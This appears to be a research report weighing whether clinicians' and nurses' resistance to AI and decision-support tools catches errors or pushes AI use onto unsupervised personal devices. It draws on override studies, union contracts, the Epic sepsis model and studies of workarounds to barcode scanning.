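# Does Professional Resistance to AI Tools Catch Errors or Drive Unsupervised Use?

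## What resistance and unsupervised use mean, and what has to be measured

Professional resistance to AI is the rejection of AI tools by the people who are supposed to use them, such as doctors, nurses, social workers, judges and lawyers. It ranges from a doctor closing a warning on a screen to a union bargaining over which products a hospital may buy. Some believe it lets trained people stop wrong outputs and bad products before they do harm. Others believe it pushes AI use onto personal accounts and phones, where nobody checks it. A third group sees objections as information about what is wrong with a tool and would use them to redesign it.

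### A dismissed warning

In *Alarm fatigue is problem. Here’s a pragmatic solution*, the family physician Hans Duvefelt (2017) described prescribing an antibiotic to a man with chronic lung disease who was also taking dofetilide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. A big red warning appeared, and Duvefelt closed it without reading it. The pharmacy called to question the prescription, and he switched to a different antibiotic.

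The warning was right. The antibiotic, Bactrim, contains trimethoprim, and Pfizer's prescribing information for dofetilide rules out the combination because trimethoprim substantially raises the level of dofetilide in the blood. Too much dofetilide can cause a fatal disturbance in the heart's rhythm.

By his account, Duvefelt had needed only one of the patient's warnings, the one he missed. He later printed the rest, which filled eight pages. He counted 61 headed "extreme caution", including one about a skin cream and the man's diabetes, and 32 more headed "use cautiously". He had set the system to interrupt him only for severe interactions, but it still interrupted him with almost every prescription.

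That red box comes from clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings or advice. Clinicians have had such systems since the 1980s, according to Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. An alert typically interrupts the clinician's work. At the Alabama hospital that Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a drug allergy alert halts the order until the prescriber accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a list. An override is a professional's decision to go against a system's warning or recommendation.

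Newer tools predict, draft and advise. Examples in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) include software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, proposes a summary of a radiologist's findings, or lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values. Language models such as ChatGPT, which answer typed questions in prose, can draft and advise on almost anything a doctor asks about. These outputs are harder to check than a drug alert. A pharmacist can look up a drug interaction in a reference book, but a doctor who wants to find what a drafted summary left out has to read the full record, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

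Duvefelt's reflex is a case of alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because they receive too many that do not matter. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a patient-safety site funded by the US government, cites a study in which the monitors on one hospital's 66 adult intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. Most alerts from prescribing systems are clinically inconsequential, and clinicians ought to ignore them, but the habit carries over to the few that matter.

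### Four practices that go by the name of resistance

Overriding one output is the smallest of these practices and the easiest to study, because it leaves an entry in a log, but that entry can mislead. Prescribers at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, but the most common reason they gave, in 42.8% of cases, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital often recorded that they would monitor the patient, or adjust the dose, as the alert recommended. Those doctors may have gone ahead with the drug and taken part of the advice, but recorded reasons are not always reliable. Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, to get past the alert.

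For this reason some researchers have experts review the patient's record afterwards, and count an override as appropriate if the reviewers judge it to have been right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction alerts in primary care, applied a test of this kind.

Not using a tool at all leaves much less evidence. A doctor who never opens the diagnostic assistant misses its good advice as well as its bad, and nobody can tell afterwards which advice she would have rejected.

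Collective refusal or bargaining happens a step earlier, when a union or a group of staff objects to a product rather than to a particular output. The group may want the product kept out altogether, or it may accept the product on certain terms. For example, a rule that no nurse faces discipline for overriding the product protects later overrides.

Professional bodies, such as medical colleges and bar associations, can write rules that apply to their members no matter who employs them. These rules may forbid a use of AI, or permit it but require members to verify every output.

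This report uses "management restriction" to mean an employer's ban, block or slow approval of a tool, as distinct from professional resistance. The distinction matters because much of the evidence on unapproved AI concerns employers. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 357 physicians wrote about AI in their work, and found doctors using ChatGPT to make up for gaps in the systems their institutions provided. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026), a commentary on that study from Boston Children's Hospital, describes physicians who "quietly route around governance" when the institution responds slowly. Neither paper describes colleagues refusing a tool.

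If a hospital blocks a chatbot and its doctors open the same chatbot on their phones, that is evidence about blocking. It is evidence about a union's refusal only if the refusal leads the hospital to withhold the tool and staff who wanted it then behave as they would under a ban. Both conditions are plausible, but the Swedish answers don't establish either.

### Unapproved, unsupervised and displaced use

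Shadow IT, which predates chatbots, is technology that staff use for work without their organisation's approval. When that technology is AI, much of the literature calls it "shadow AI". The Swedish doctors mostly used ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. Petersson and colleagues classified their use this way because the tools had not gone through the conformity assessment that European Union law requires of medical software, and because the employers had neither bought nor endorsed them.

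The two grounds do not always occur together, so "unapproved" covers people in different positions. A doctor who consults ChatGPT about a diagnosis after her hospital has forbidden it breaks a rule. A doctor who uses it to tidy up an administrative letter at a hospital with no policy may break none, since Petersson and colleagues describe administrative use and personal study as technically legal in the EU, in contrast to clinical use. A third doctor pays for his own subscription with his head of department's knowledge, and nobody minds. All three would be counted in the same percentage in a survey on the use of tools the employer has not approved, although only the first has much reason to hide what she does.

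Unsupervised use is AI use that the organisation does not log, review or monitor, whether or not a rule forbids it. It overlaps with unapproved use but is not the same. If a hospital licenses a chatbot for all its staff and keeps no record of what they ask, the use is approved but unsupervised. An employer that logs visits to a forbidden AI site is, to some extent, supervising unapproved use.

Displacement is the causal claim that AI use moves from the formal channel to an unapproved one because somebody refused or blocked the formal channel, or because it never existed. Rader and Brownstein mention an older example, clinicians who photographed wounds on their own phones and shared the pictures over messaging apps before secure image-sharing systems existed. Not all unapproved use is displacement. Some of the Swedish physicians tried the tools out of curiosity, and might well have done so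 even with an approved product available. To measure displacement, a researcher needs to know what people would have done had the formal tool been available, which a count of unapproved users cannot show.

### When rejection helps

AI advice can be right or wrong, and the professional can accept or reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how presentation affects people's use of AI advice, names the four possible combinations.

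| | Professional accepts | Professional rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

Other researchers, as in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), call it over-reliance when users accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs the professional rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs the professional rejects.

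Let e be the share of advice that is wrong, L1 the average harm avoided by rejecting a piece of wrong advice, and L2 the average harm done by rejecting a piece of right advice. Compared with accepting everything, rejection helps when

e × c × L1 > (1 − e) × f × L2

Whether doctors' rejections help patients depends partly on how often the tool is wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Doctors reject 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, and each wrong recommendation followed or right one rejected causes one unit of harm. Their rejections prevent 60 units of harm and cause 45, a net benefit of 15. The vendor then improves the tool until only 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. If the doctors are just as careful and reject wrong and right recommendations at the same rates as before, their rejections prevent 12 units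 of harm and cause 49, a net harm of 37.

When the harms are equal, the break-even point is e = f / (c + f), an error share of about 8% for these doctors. It changes a lot when the harms are unequal. Most of Duvefelt's warnings called for no action, so e was high. But obeying one of those warnings would usually have meant a needless change of drug, so L1 was small, while dismissing the dofetilide warning could have killed the patient.

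A group that refuses a product altogether sets both rates to 100%. In the example, that would avoid 100 units of harm and forgo 900 units of benefit. Outright refusal is therefore justified only if the tool is wrong very often, or if its errors are far worse than the loss of its good advice.

Measured catch rates can be low. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 Australian medical students nine invented cases each on a simulated prescribing system. Every case included one drug that the patient should not have. The software flagged that drug in some cases, missed it and flagged a safe one in others, and did no checking in the rest. The students could open a drug reference from the alert itself and had been told to double-check. They overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases, so f is 8.3%. They obeyed false alerts in 64.3%, so the catch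 rate is 35.7%. At those rates, and if both errors do equal harm, rejection does more good than harm only if more than about 19% of alerts are wrong.

The students showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. Lyell and colleagues found both. When the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug, students missed it in 77.8% of cases, compared with 49.1% when they had no software checking. The inequality leaves out this harm because a professional can't override advice that the software never gave.

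Alert fatigue raises both the catch rate (c) and the false rejection rate (f), while automation bias lowers both. A tired prescriber who dismisses every alert has rates near 100%, and one who trusts the tool has low rates. The gap between c and f measures whether prescribers are telling good advice from bad, and it is small in both cases.

Overall scores can hide that gap. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of trials. As the researchers added detail and explanations to the advice, the share of trials in which participants correctly accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. It rose because participants accepted more advice, not because they got better at spotting errors. Someone who accepted all of the advice would have scored 75%, so if accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm, these participants' rejections failed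 the test above.

A further complication in L1 is that rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a right decision, since a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a scheme that records what people decide before they see the advice, and credits them with correct self-reliance only if they were right at the start and kept their answer. Studies that count only acceptances and rejections will tend to overstate how much rejecting wrong advice improves decisions.

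### The three quantities in dispute

The first thing to measure is how well professionals judge which of the tool's outputs to reject. This requires the rates at which they reject wrong and correct outputs, the share of outputs that are wrong, and some estimate of the harm from accepting a wrong output and from rejecting a correct one, none of which can be worked out from the number of overrides alone.

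The other two quantities are how much AI use resistance displaces from approved tools to unsupervised ones, and how much more harm each displaced use does as a result. The loss from displacement is the product of the two. If the department of the doctors who came out 15 units ahead also drives 100 uses of AI to personal phones through its objections, and each does a tenth of a unit more harm than it would have done in the approved tool, the loss is 10 and resistance is still a net benefit. If each does a fifth of a unit more harm, the loss is 20, which outweighs the gain. Displaced uses could even do less harm than approved ones if the chatbot on the phone is much better than the hospital's product and supervision was not catching many errors.

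Resistance may catch errors through one kind of act and drive unsupervised use through another. A doctor who overrides an alert stays inside the formal system with the tool still in front of her, and has little reason to take the question elsewhere. A committee that keeps a product out of the hospital catches no individual errors, but it leaves everyone who wanted the product looking for another way to get it. Drug alert logs could show that doctors were right to override, while surveys of phone use could still show that committee refusals led to unsupervised use.

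## The case that resistance works as a safety brake

Nurses' unions have argued most loudly that staff should be free to refuse an AI system's recommendations. They cite incidents like one at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman came into the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Nurse Adam Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that because her kidneys were not working properly, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

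Hart believes he averted a life-threatening complication. Nobody can confirm that, because the woman never got the fluids, and the hospital would not comment. But he gave a reason that another clinician could assess on the spot, and the doctor acted on it.

### What the software has no data on

Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models work mostly from the electronic record, which leaves out how patients walk or answer questions. The record can also be wrong. James Walker, a nurse at Munson in Traverse City, Michigan, told Interlochen Public Radio (2026) that a reading from a badly placed blood pressure cuff, for example, goes straight into the system.

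Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the California Nurses Association, gave Local News Matters a hypothetical example in which a heart patient messages to ask for a nitroglycerin refill because of chest discomfort. Software that sorts patients' messages files it as a refill request and sends it to the pharmacy, whereas a nurse would have seen a possible heart attack. This example is less convincing now than the cuff example, because a current language model would probably notice the chest discomfort, but no model can correct a bad reading if nothing else in the record looks odd.

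US states license nurses individually, and a nurse who carries out an order that a competent nurse would recognise as dangerous can be disciplined or sued, even if a doctor or a protocol called for it. Unions argue that nurses who bear this responsibility need the power to refuse.

In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, 40% of respondents said they could not override algorithms' predictions about patient outcomes (Healthcare Brew, 2024). A union polling its own members is not a neutral source, but individual accounts support the finding. *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (The Markup, 2026) reports that Pa Vue, an advice nurse at the California health system, says she has seen colleagues lose performance points for going against software recommendations. In July 2026, California legislators were considering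 a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation for such overrides.

### Buying time for a test

Unions also want hospitals to hold back AI products until someone has tested them. KQED reported that nurses protesting at Kaiser in 2024 called on health care employers to pause the rollout of new AI. National Nurses United demanded that workers and unions be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed in the workplace". Kaiser answered that it tests its tools rigorously for safety, accuracy and equity. The unions' worry has some basis, since no single body approves hospital AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and hospitals often have to validate tools themselves.

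Delaying a tool helps only if someone tests it in the meantime and ordinary use would have taken longer to expose a bad one. Suppose a tool is equally likely to prevent or cause ten harms a month, and a hospital plans to use it over the next two years. If the hospital installs it untested and never learns which kind it has, the expected gain is zero. If staff hold it up for three months while someone tests it, and the hospital then installs it only if it works, the expected gain is 105 harms prevented. But a hospital that installed the tool at once, and removed it within three months if it proved harmful, would do at least as well.

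In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began testing the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the rollout. She and her colleagues asked how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts. By her account, the leadership had few clear answers. Managers told the nurses that the device could help detect bleeding strokes early. Beebe objected that the vital signs it tracked change late in a stroke, after symptoms it did not measure, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking.

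UC Davis dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says that nurses were catching the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. The hospital says, more mildly, that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Both accounts support the nurses' doubts about the product. But the hospital dropped it because of how it compared with existing practice, and nobody could have tested the nurses' doubts that way if they had kept the device off the ward altogether.

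### What nurses have won

The strongest contract term on record, from 2024, bars the use of AI without the nurses' union's approval at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, according to National Nurses United, as reported in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital in New York later won a review of AI before the hospital uses it. LRI Online's *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?*, written for employers, predicts that other nursing unions will copy that approach.

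Contracts signed in 2026 mostly give nurses less than a veto. At Munson, managers must notify the union of new AI technology and give nurses a chance to meet and discuss it, according to the union's summary in a later report by Interlochen Public Radio (2026). The contract also defines artificial intelligence, which may be more important than it sounds.

At Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners ratified a three-year contract on October 26, less than two weeks after 99% of those voting had authorised a strike. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) lists among its terms the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". By November 2, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette had given the AI terms their own article, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI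 guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network, welcomed the contract in a statement that discussed wages and benefits but did not mention AI. The network already uses AI cameras that monitor patients and, as one of its staff told PublicSource, warn a nurse about 45 seconds before a likely fall. The cameras also let one nurse watch patients remotely, so a term on staffing ratios bears directly on how the network can use them.

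The best source for wording on overrides is the contract that ended a six-week strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital in February 2026. Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, published by a socialist website hostile to the union's leaders, reports that a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use clinical judgment. The language on jobs is weaker. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", the hospital and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Nurses also cannot stop the hospital from installing the products that make these recommendations.

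Kaiser has taken different positions with different unions. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) examines a 2025 agreement between the company and an alliance of health care unions. Kaiser's Northern California therapists have had a harder time. They asked for contract language on AI that Kaiser had already accepted in Southern California. One of them, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, told KQED that managers said they did not intend to replace staff but would not put that in writing because they needed "flexibility". When the therapists struck in March 2026, the California Nurses Association expected more than 23,000 of its members to join them for a day, according to KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*.

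Kaiser's advice nurses, who answer patients' calls, told The Markup in July 2026 that managers question them about calls longer than 15 minutes and that software tries to predict each day whether they are being unproductive. One nurse said fear of a lower score made her hold back from comforting a woman who had just learned she was dying of cancer. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess staff and says that people review and oversee its tools.

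In summer 2024 Kaiser also began testing AI that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. The nurses circulated a petition, and the test ended that November, although managers told union representatives that it might return. The timing suggests that the petition helped, but Kaiser would not answer questions about the tool, and the test may have ended as planned. It is even harder to tell whether patients benefited. One nurse said the AI "would grade us wrong all the time", but nobody has published its error rate. A 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times. Advice nurses rarely learn what happened to a caller, so they can't provide the missing evidence.

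### Montefiore

Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, went on strike on January 12, 2026, and ratified a new contract on February 11. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said the deal included AI protections (Fortune, 2026). When 12 nurses in the utilization review department returned to work, they found a new tool from Datavant. Their job was to read patients' charts and show insurers that the care was medically necessary. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for almost 40 years, told Prism (2026) that the nurses thought the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike. Once the caseload returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it. Letters dated May 28 gave all 12 nurses 45 days' notice.

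The union says Montefiore replaced twelve nurses with AI and broke the contract. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Shuler asks the hospital to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support nurses. In the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), her colleague Ajita Mathew predicts that "the complicated cases are the ones the machine will get wrong".

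Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and describes Datavant's product as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. According to Mathew, managers said it was not AI. Datavant describes its product as an AI platform on its website, and the hospital did not tell Prism whether the program uses AI.

A clause about AI may not apply if the tool is not AI, so a definition like the one at Munson is worth bargaining for. A right to override would not have helped the 12 nurses, because only a nurse still in the department can use it, and Montefiore removed the people who would have noticed a mistake. It isn't known whether the new process makes more mistakes than the nurses did. Mathew's prediction is plausible, and Montefiore could test it by comparing insurers' denials before and after July.

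### Three older disputes

The recent disputes are too new, or too poorly documented, to show whether the objectors were right. Three older ones have had time to reach an outcome.

The clearest example of an objection stopping a product comes from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. In late 2002 the hospital introduced an order-entry system that required doctors to type in the prescriptions and tests they used to write by hand. Hundreds of doctors complained that it took too much time and endangered patients, and the hospital suspended it in January 2003, after about three months. Two years later, Ceci Connolly reported in the Washington Post that the hospital had gone back to handwritten orders (*Cedars-Sinai Doctors Cling to Pen and Paper*, 2005).

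Evidence from other hospitals suggests that the doctors' fear was reasonable. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han et al., 2005) studied children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital and found that their death rate rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after the hospital installed such a system. A Seattle children's hospital later introduced the same vendor's product and found no such rise, so the outcome depended heavily on how a hospital introduced the system. Order entry later became standard across the United States, and Cedars-Sinai adopted it about a decade after the revolt, as part of Epic's hospital records software. The doctors were probably right about the system they were given, but their hospital also went years without the kind of tool that, in better versions, catches dangerous prescriptions.

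Resistance to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, was quieter. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the software largely on invented cases rather than the outcomes of real patients. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The software had suggested a drug combination including bevacizumab, which carries a warning about haemorrhage, for an invented lung cancer patient with severe bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from testing. A doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that his colleagues could not use the product for most cases.

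Studies of Watson mostly measured how often it agreed with local doctors. At a cancer centre in Bengaluru, India, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its advice with a panel's decisions on 638 breast cancer cases. Watson matched the panel's original decisions in 73% of cases, and 93% when the panel reviewed the cases again without seeing Watson's answers. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and dropped the project. These figures don't show whether the sceptics were right, because either the doctors or the software could have been wrong when they disagreed. No group of doctors forced a withdrawal. Hospitals lost interest, and IBM sold most of its Watson Health business in 2022. Oncologists who didn't use the product probably contributed to its decline, since few hospitals keep paying for software their doctors don't use, as did the press and IBM's inflated promises.

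The best-measured example is Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to score patients' risk. Nurses complained about being bound by it. At UC Davis they could not question its results without a doctor's approval, Healthcare Brew reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Epic had published little about how well the model worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

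Those results favour the nurses, but they do not show that ignoring every alert would have been safe. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Clinicians had given antibiotics in good time in most of those, leaving 183 patients whom an alert might have helped. Ignoring every alert would have spared staff 6,128 needless responses and given up at most 183 chances to treat someone sooner. That would have been better than responding to every alert only if a delay in treating sepsis did less than about 33 times the harm of a needless response. A delay could easily do more harm than that if the response is just a glance at the chart, but a false alarm can itself be dangerous if it leads to a large dose of fluid for a patient with failing kidneys, as in Hart's case.

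In another Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the original model did barely better than chance when they used only scores from before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of its apparent accuracy came from data that reflected what staff already suspected. The model could still be useful in the right setting. At a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the model's alerts, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them.

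Nurses' objections did not force Epic to change the model. A committee with the authority to turn it off at the University of Michigan's hospital did so in April 2020, when the pandemic set off a wave of spurious alerts. Epic's revision followed the 2021 study and a run of critical reporting. In 2022 STAT reported that Epic was changing its definition of when sepsis begins, relying less on doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Epic says the second version performs better and that clinical studies found its model improved outcomes. Nurses had been right that something was wrong, but showing how much took researchers with access to thousands of records.

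These disputes are well known partly because the products were doubtful. A fair test of resistance as a safeguard would also count the good tools that staff delayed or kept out, but those cases seldom make the news. There are far more data on a separate question, how often individual overrides are right.

### Jobs as well as patients

Critics say unions defend jobs and present it as patient safety. Union leaders openly say they want to protect jobs. Laura Nilsson, who heads the Munson nurses' union, told a town hall that nurses did not want technology to replace their judgment, and added, "We don't want it to take jobs." Some objections have little to do with errors. In August 2026, nurses stopped traffic in eight cities to demand that hospitals cut ties with the data company Palantir because of its support for immigration enforcement, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide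 civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026).

The unions' defenders reply that a mixed motive does not make a warning false, and they are right. Beebe's views on staffing don't affect whether her point about strokes was true. The same reasoning applies to employers, since a hospital that praises a tool may also hope to cut its payroll.

Motive affects how much an outsider can learn from an objection without being able to check the reasons behind it. Suppose half of all new products are bad, and a union objects to 90% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. Its objection raises the chance that a product is bad only from 50% to about 53%. The objection would be far more informative if the union accepted most good products. Tech Policy Press describes National Nurses United as more adversarial than most American unions, though the union does not reject AI outright. Shuler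 told the Guardian, in remarks quoted in TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), that nurses were not against technology and that "the issue is with new tech without evidence". A hospital that doubts her can produce the evidence and see whether the nurses still object.

Sometimes a job that resistance protects is also a safety check. Having a licensed nurse do Montefiore's final review would preserve a salaried job, and that nurse would be the person most likely to notice that the software had left something out of a patient's file.

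## The case that resistance drives use out of sight

When staff keep an AI product out of a hospital, somebody still has to do the work it would have done. Suppose a hospital plans to buy a chatbot that drafts discharge letters, but drops the plan after a committee of doctors objects that it invents details. One doctor who wanted it still has nine letters to write at seven in the evening, and a free chatbot on her phone can draft them in minutes. She pastes in the patients' notes, uses the drafts and tells nobody, because her colleagues have just condemned this kind of software and she has probably broken confidentiality rules.

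The hospital can no longer choose which AI product the doctor uses, remove patients' names from what she enters or log what she asks. Nobody else knows that a machine drafted the letters, so nobody checks them for the invented details that worried the committee. If the doctor spots one, she corrects it and her colleagues never hear about it. An investigator looking into harm caused by one she missed would find an ordinary letter with her name on it. Even if the committee was right about the product's faults, patients could be worse off than with a faulty tool that somebody was monitoring.

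A committee's refusal can drive AI use out of sight even when most doctors respect it. If nine in ten comply, the tenth may still use AI on her phone, and wider support for the refusal gives her more reason to keep quiet. Surveys of unapproved AI use can test parts of this argument, but the reasoning comes from research, older than chatbots, on why people went around the systems their employers gave them.

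### Why staff bring in their own systems

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 works published between 2000 and 2018. The two most common explanations for shadow IT, each discussed in 41% of the works, were that the official system did not do what staff needed and that the IT department and the staff it served did not understand each other. The slowness of IT departments came up in 21%. These figures measure how often researchers discussed a cause, not how often it led staff to use shadow IT, and more than half of the works relied on qualitative research such as interviews. Raković, Sakal and colleagues, in *Shadow IT*, similarly say that staff mostly use shadow systems for non-routine problems that the official system has no function for.

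According to the review, secrecy matters because an organisation can do little about a system it hasn't discovered, beyond writing policies, training staff, monitoring the network and improving its own software. Once it knows about the system, it can shut it down, take it over or share responsibility for it with the people who use it. Staff don't always hide their use of such systems deliberately. Dittes and colleagues, cited by Klotz and colleagues, found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards did not know they were breaking them.

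Klotz and colleagues conclude that banning shadow IT completely does not seem reasonable, because shadow IT has benefits and a ban would damage motivation. However, they say a strict ban may make more sense for critical processes and in highly regulated businesses. Hospitals are highly regulated and have many critical processes, so the review is a weaker argument against hospital bans than its general conclusion suggests.

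*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) offers a broader theory. It defines a workaround as a deliberate change to some part of how people work that gets them past what they see as an obstacle to a goal. A workaround has four preconditions: an established way of working, a goal, an obstacle, and the ability to think of an alternative and carry it out. Before chatbots, many people lacked the skill for workarounds such as building a private database, but typing a question into ChatGPT takes almost no skill.

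Alter borrows an example from Davison and Ou (2013), who studied an international hotel chain that limited email attachments to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked social networks. Its sales and marketing staff needed to send larger files and use social networks to reach customers, so they quietly connected through the guest network. One marketing manager paid for a private connection that he used from home, with his boss's tacit support.

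A more troubling example of his comes from Vogelsmeier and colleagues (2008), who watched staff in five nursing homes use an ordering system that blocked excessive doses of a drug. Staff should have raised the blocked orders with the pharmacist or doctor, but they entered the same drug several times until the entries added up to the ordered dose. The hotel chain could have solved its problem by removing the obstacle, but in the nursing homes the obstacle was a safety check. What staff see as an unmet need may therefore be a need to get past something that protects patients.

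Poor official systems may explain less shadow use than the reviews imply. Haag and colleagues, also cited in the Klotz review, found that users and non-users of shadow systems rated the official system equally useful. They concluded that improving it would probably not stop shadow use. If that holds for AI, some doctors use private chatbots for reasons other than resistance to AI at work.

### Barcodes on doorjambs

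Nurses give hospital patients most of their drugs, and a mistake at that point is less likely to be caught than one made earlier. Many hospitals therefore introduced barcode systems. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software checks both against the order and warns the nurse of any mismatch.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed 29 of them along with pharmacists and managers, and sat in on staff meetings. At one hospital they joined a team that listed the ways giving a drug could go wrong. At the other four they analysed a month of override logs covering more than 300,000 doses.

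Researchers found 15 kinds of workaround to barcode checks on medication. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, supply closets and scanners, or wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves. When a dose required two packages, they scanned one of them twice. They turned off audible alarms that might disturb patients. Some left the computer cart in the hallway because it did not fit into the room, so they could not see its warning that they had the wrong patient.

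Koppel and colleagues traced these habits to 31 probable causes, most of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and batteries died. Insulin was kept in a refrigerator away from the cart. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. The causes also included dissatisfaction with the software and trust in it. Some nurses expected the scanner to catch any mistake, so they stopped checking the drug's name and dose by eye.

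In the logs, nurses overrode scanning for 10.3% of the drugs given and 4.2% of patient identifications. In 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan. Another 5,062 involved a missing or unreadable barcode. Only three came from nurses who saw no need to scan. Recorded reasons can be unreliable, as the Alabama prescribers admitted about theirs, but here the researchers had also seen the torn labels and dead scanners themselves.

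The most worrying workarounds leave no override in the log. If a nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb, the software records a match, although nobody has checked who is in the bed. A manager who relied on the log would count that as compliance. This is good evidence that bad systems produce records that hide what staff are doing.

The study by Koppel and colleagues is weaker evidence that hospitals don't know about the workarounds. It describes the workarounds and their causes as "neither rare nor secret". Staff reported them, committees discussed them, and anyone walking down the corridor could see a barcode on a doorjamb. Changes to equipment and hospital policy reduced several of them during the study.

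The researchers did not measure harm, only the kinds of error that each workaround made possible. But in a later year, at the four hospitals with logs, 23,828 scanner warnings apparently led staff to change which drug they gave or which patient they gave it to. A nurse who scanned a copied wristband lost the chance of such a warning. The researchers thought more rules might not have helped, because following a policy should nearly always be easier than working around it.

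### WhatsApp in the NHS

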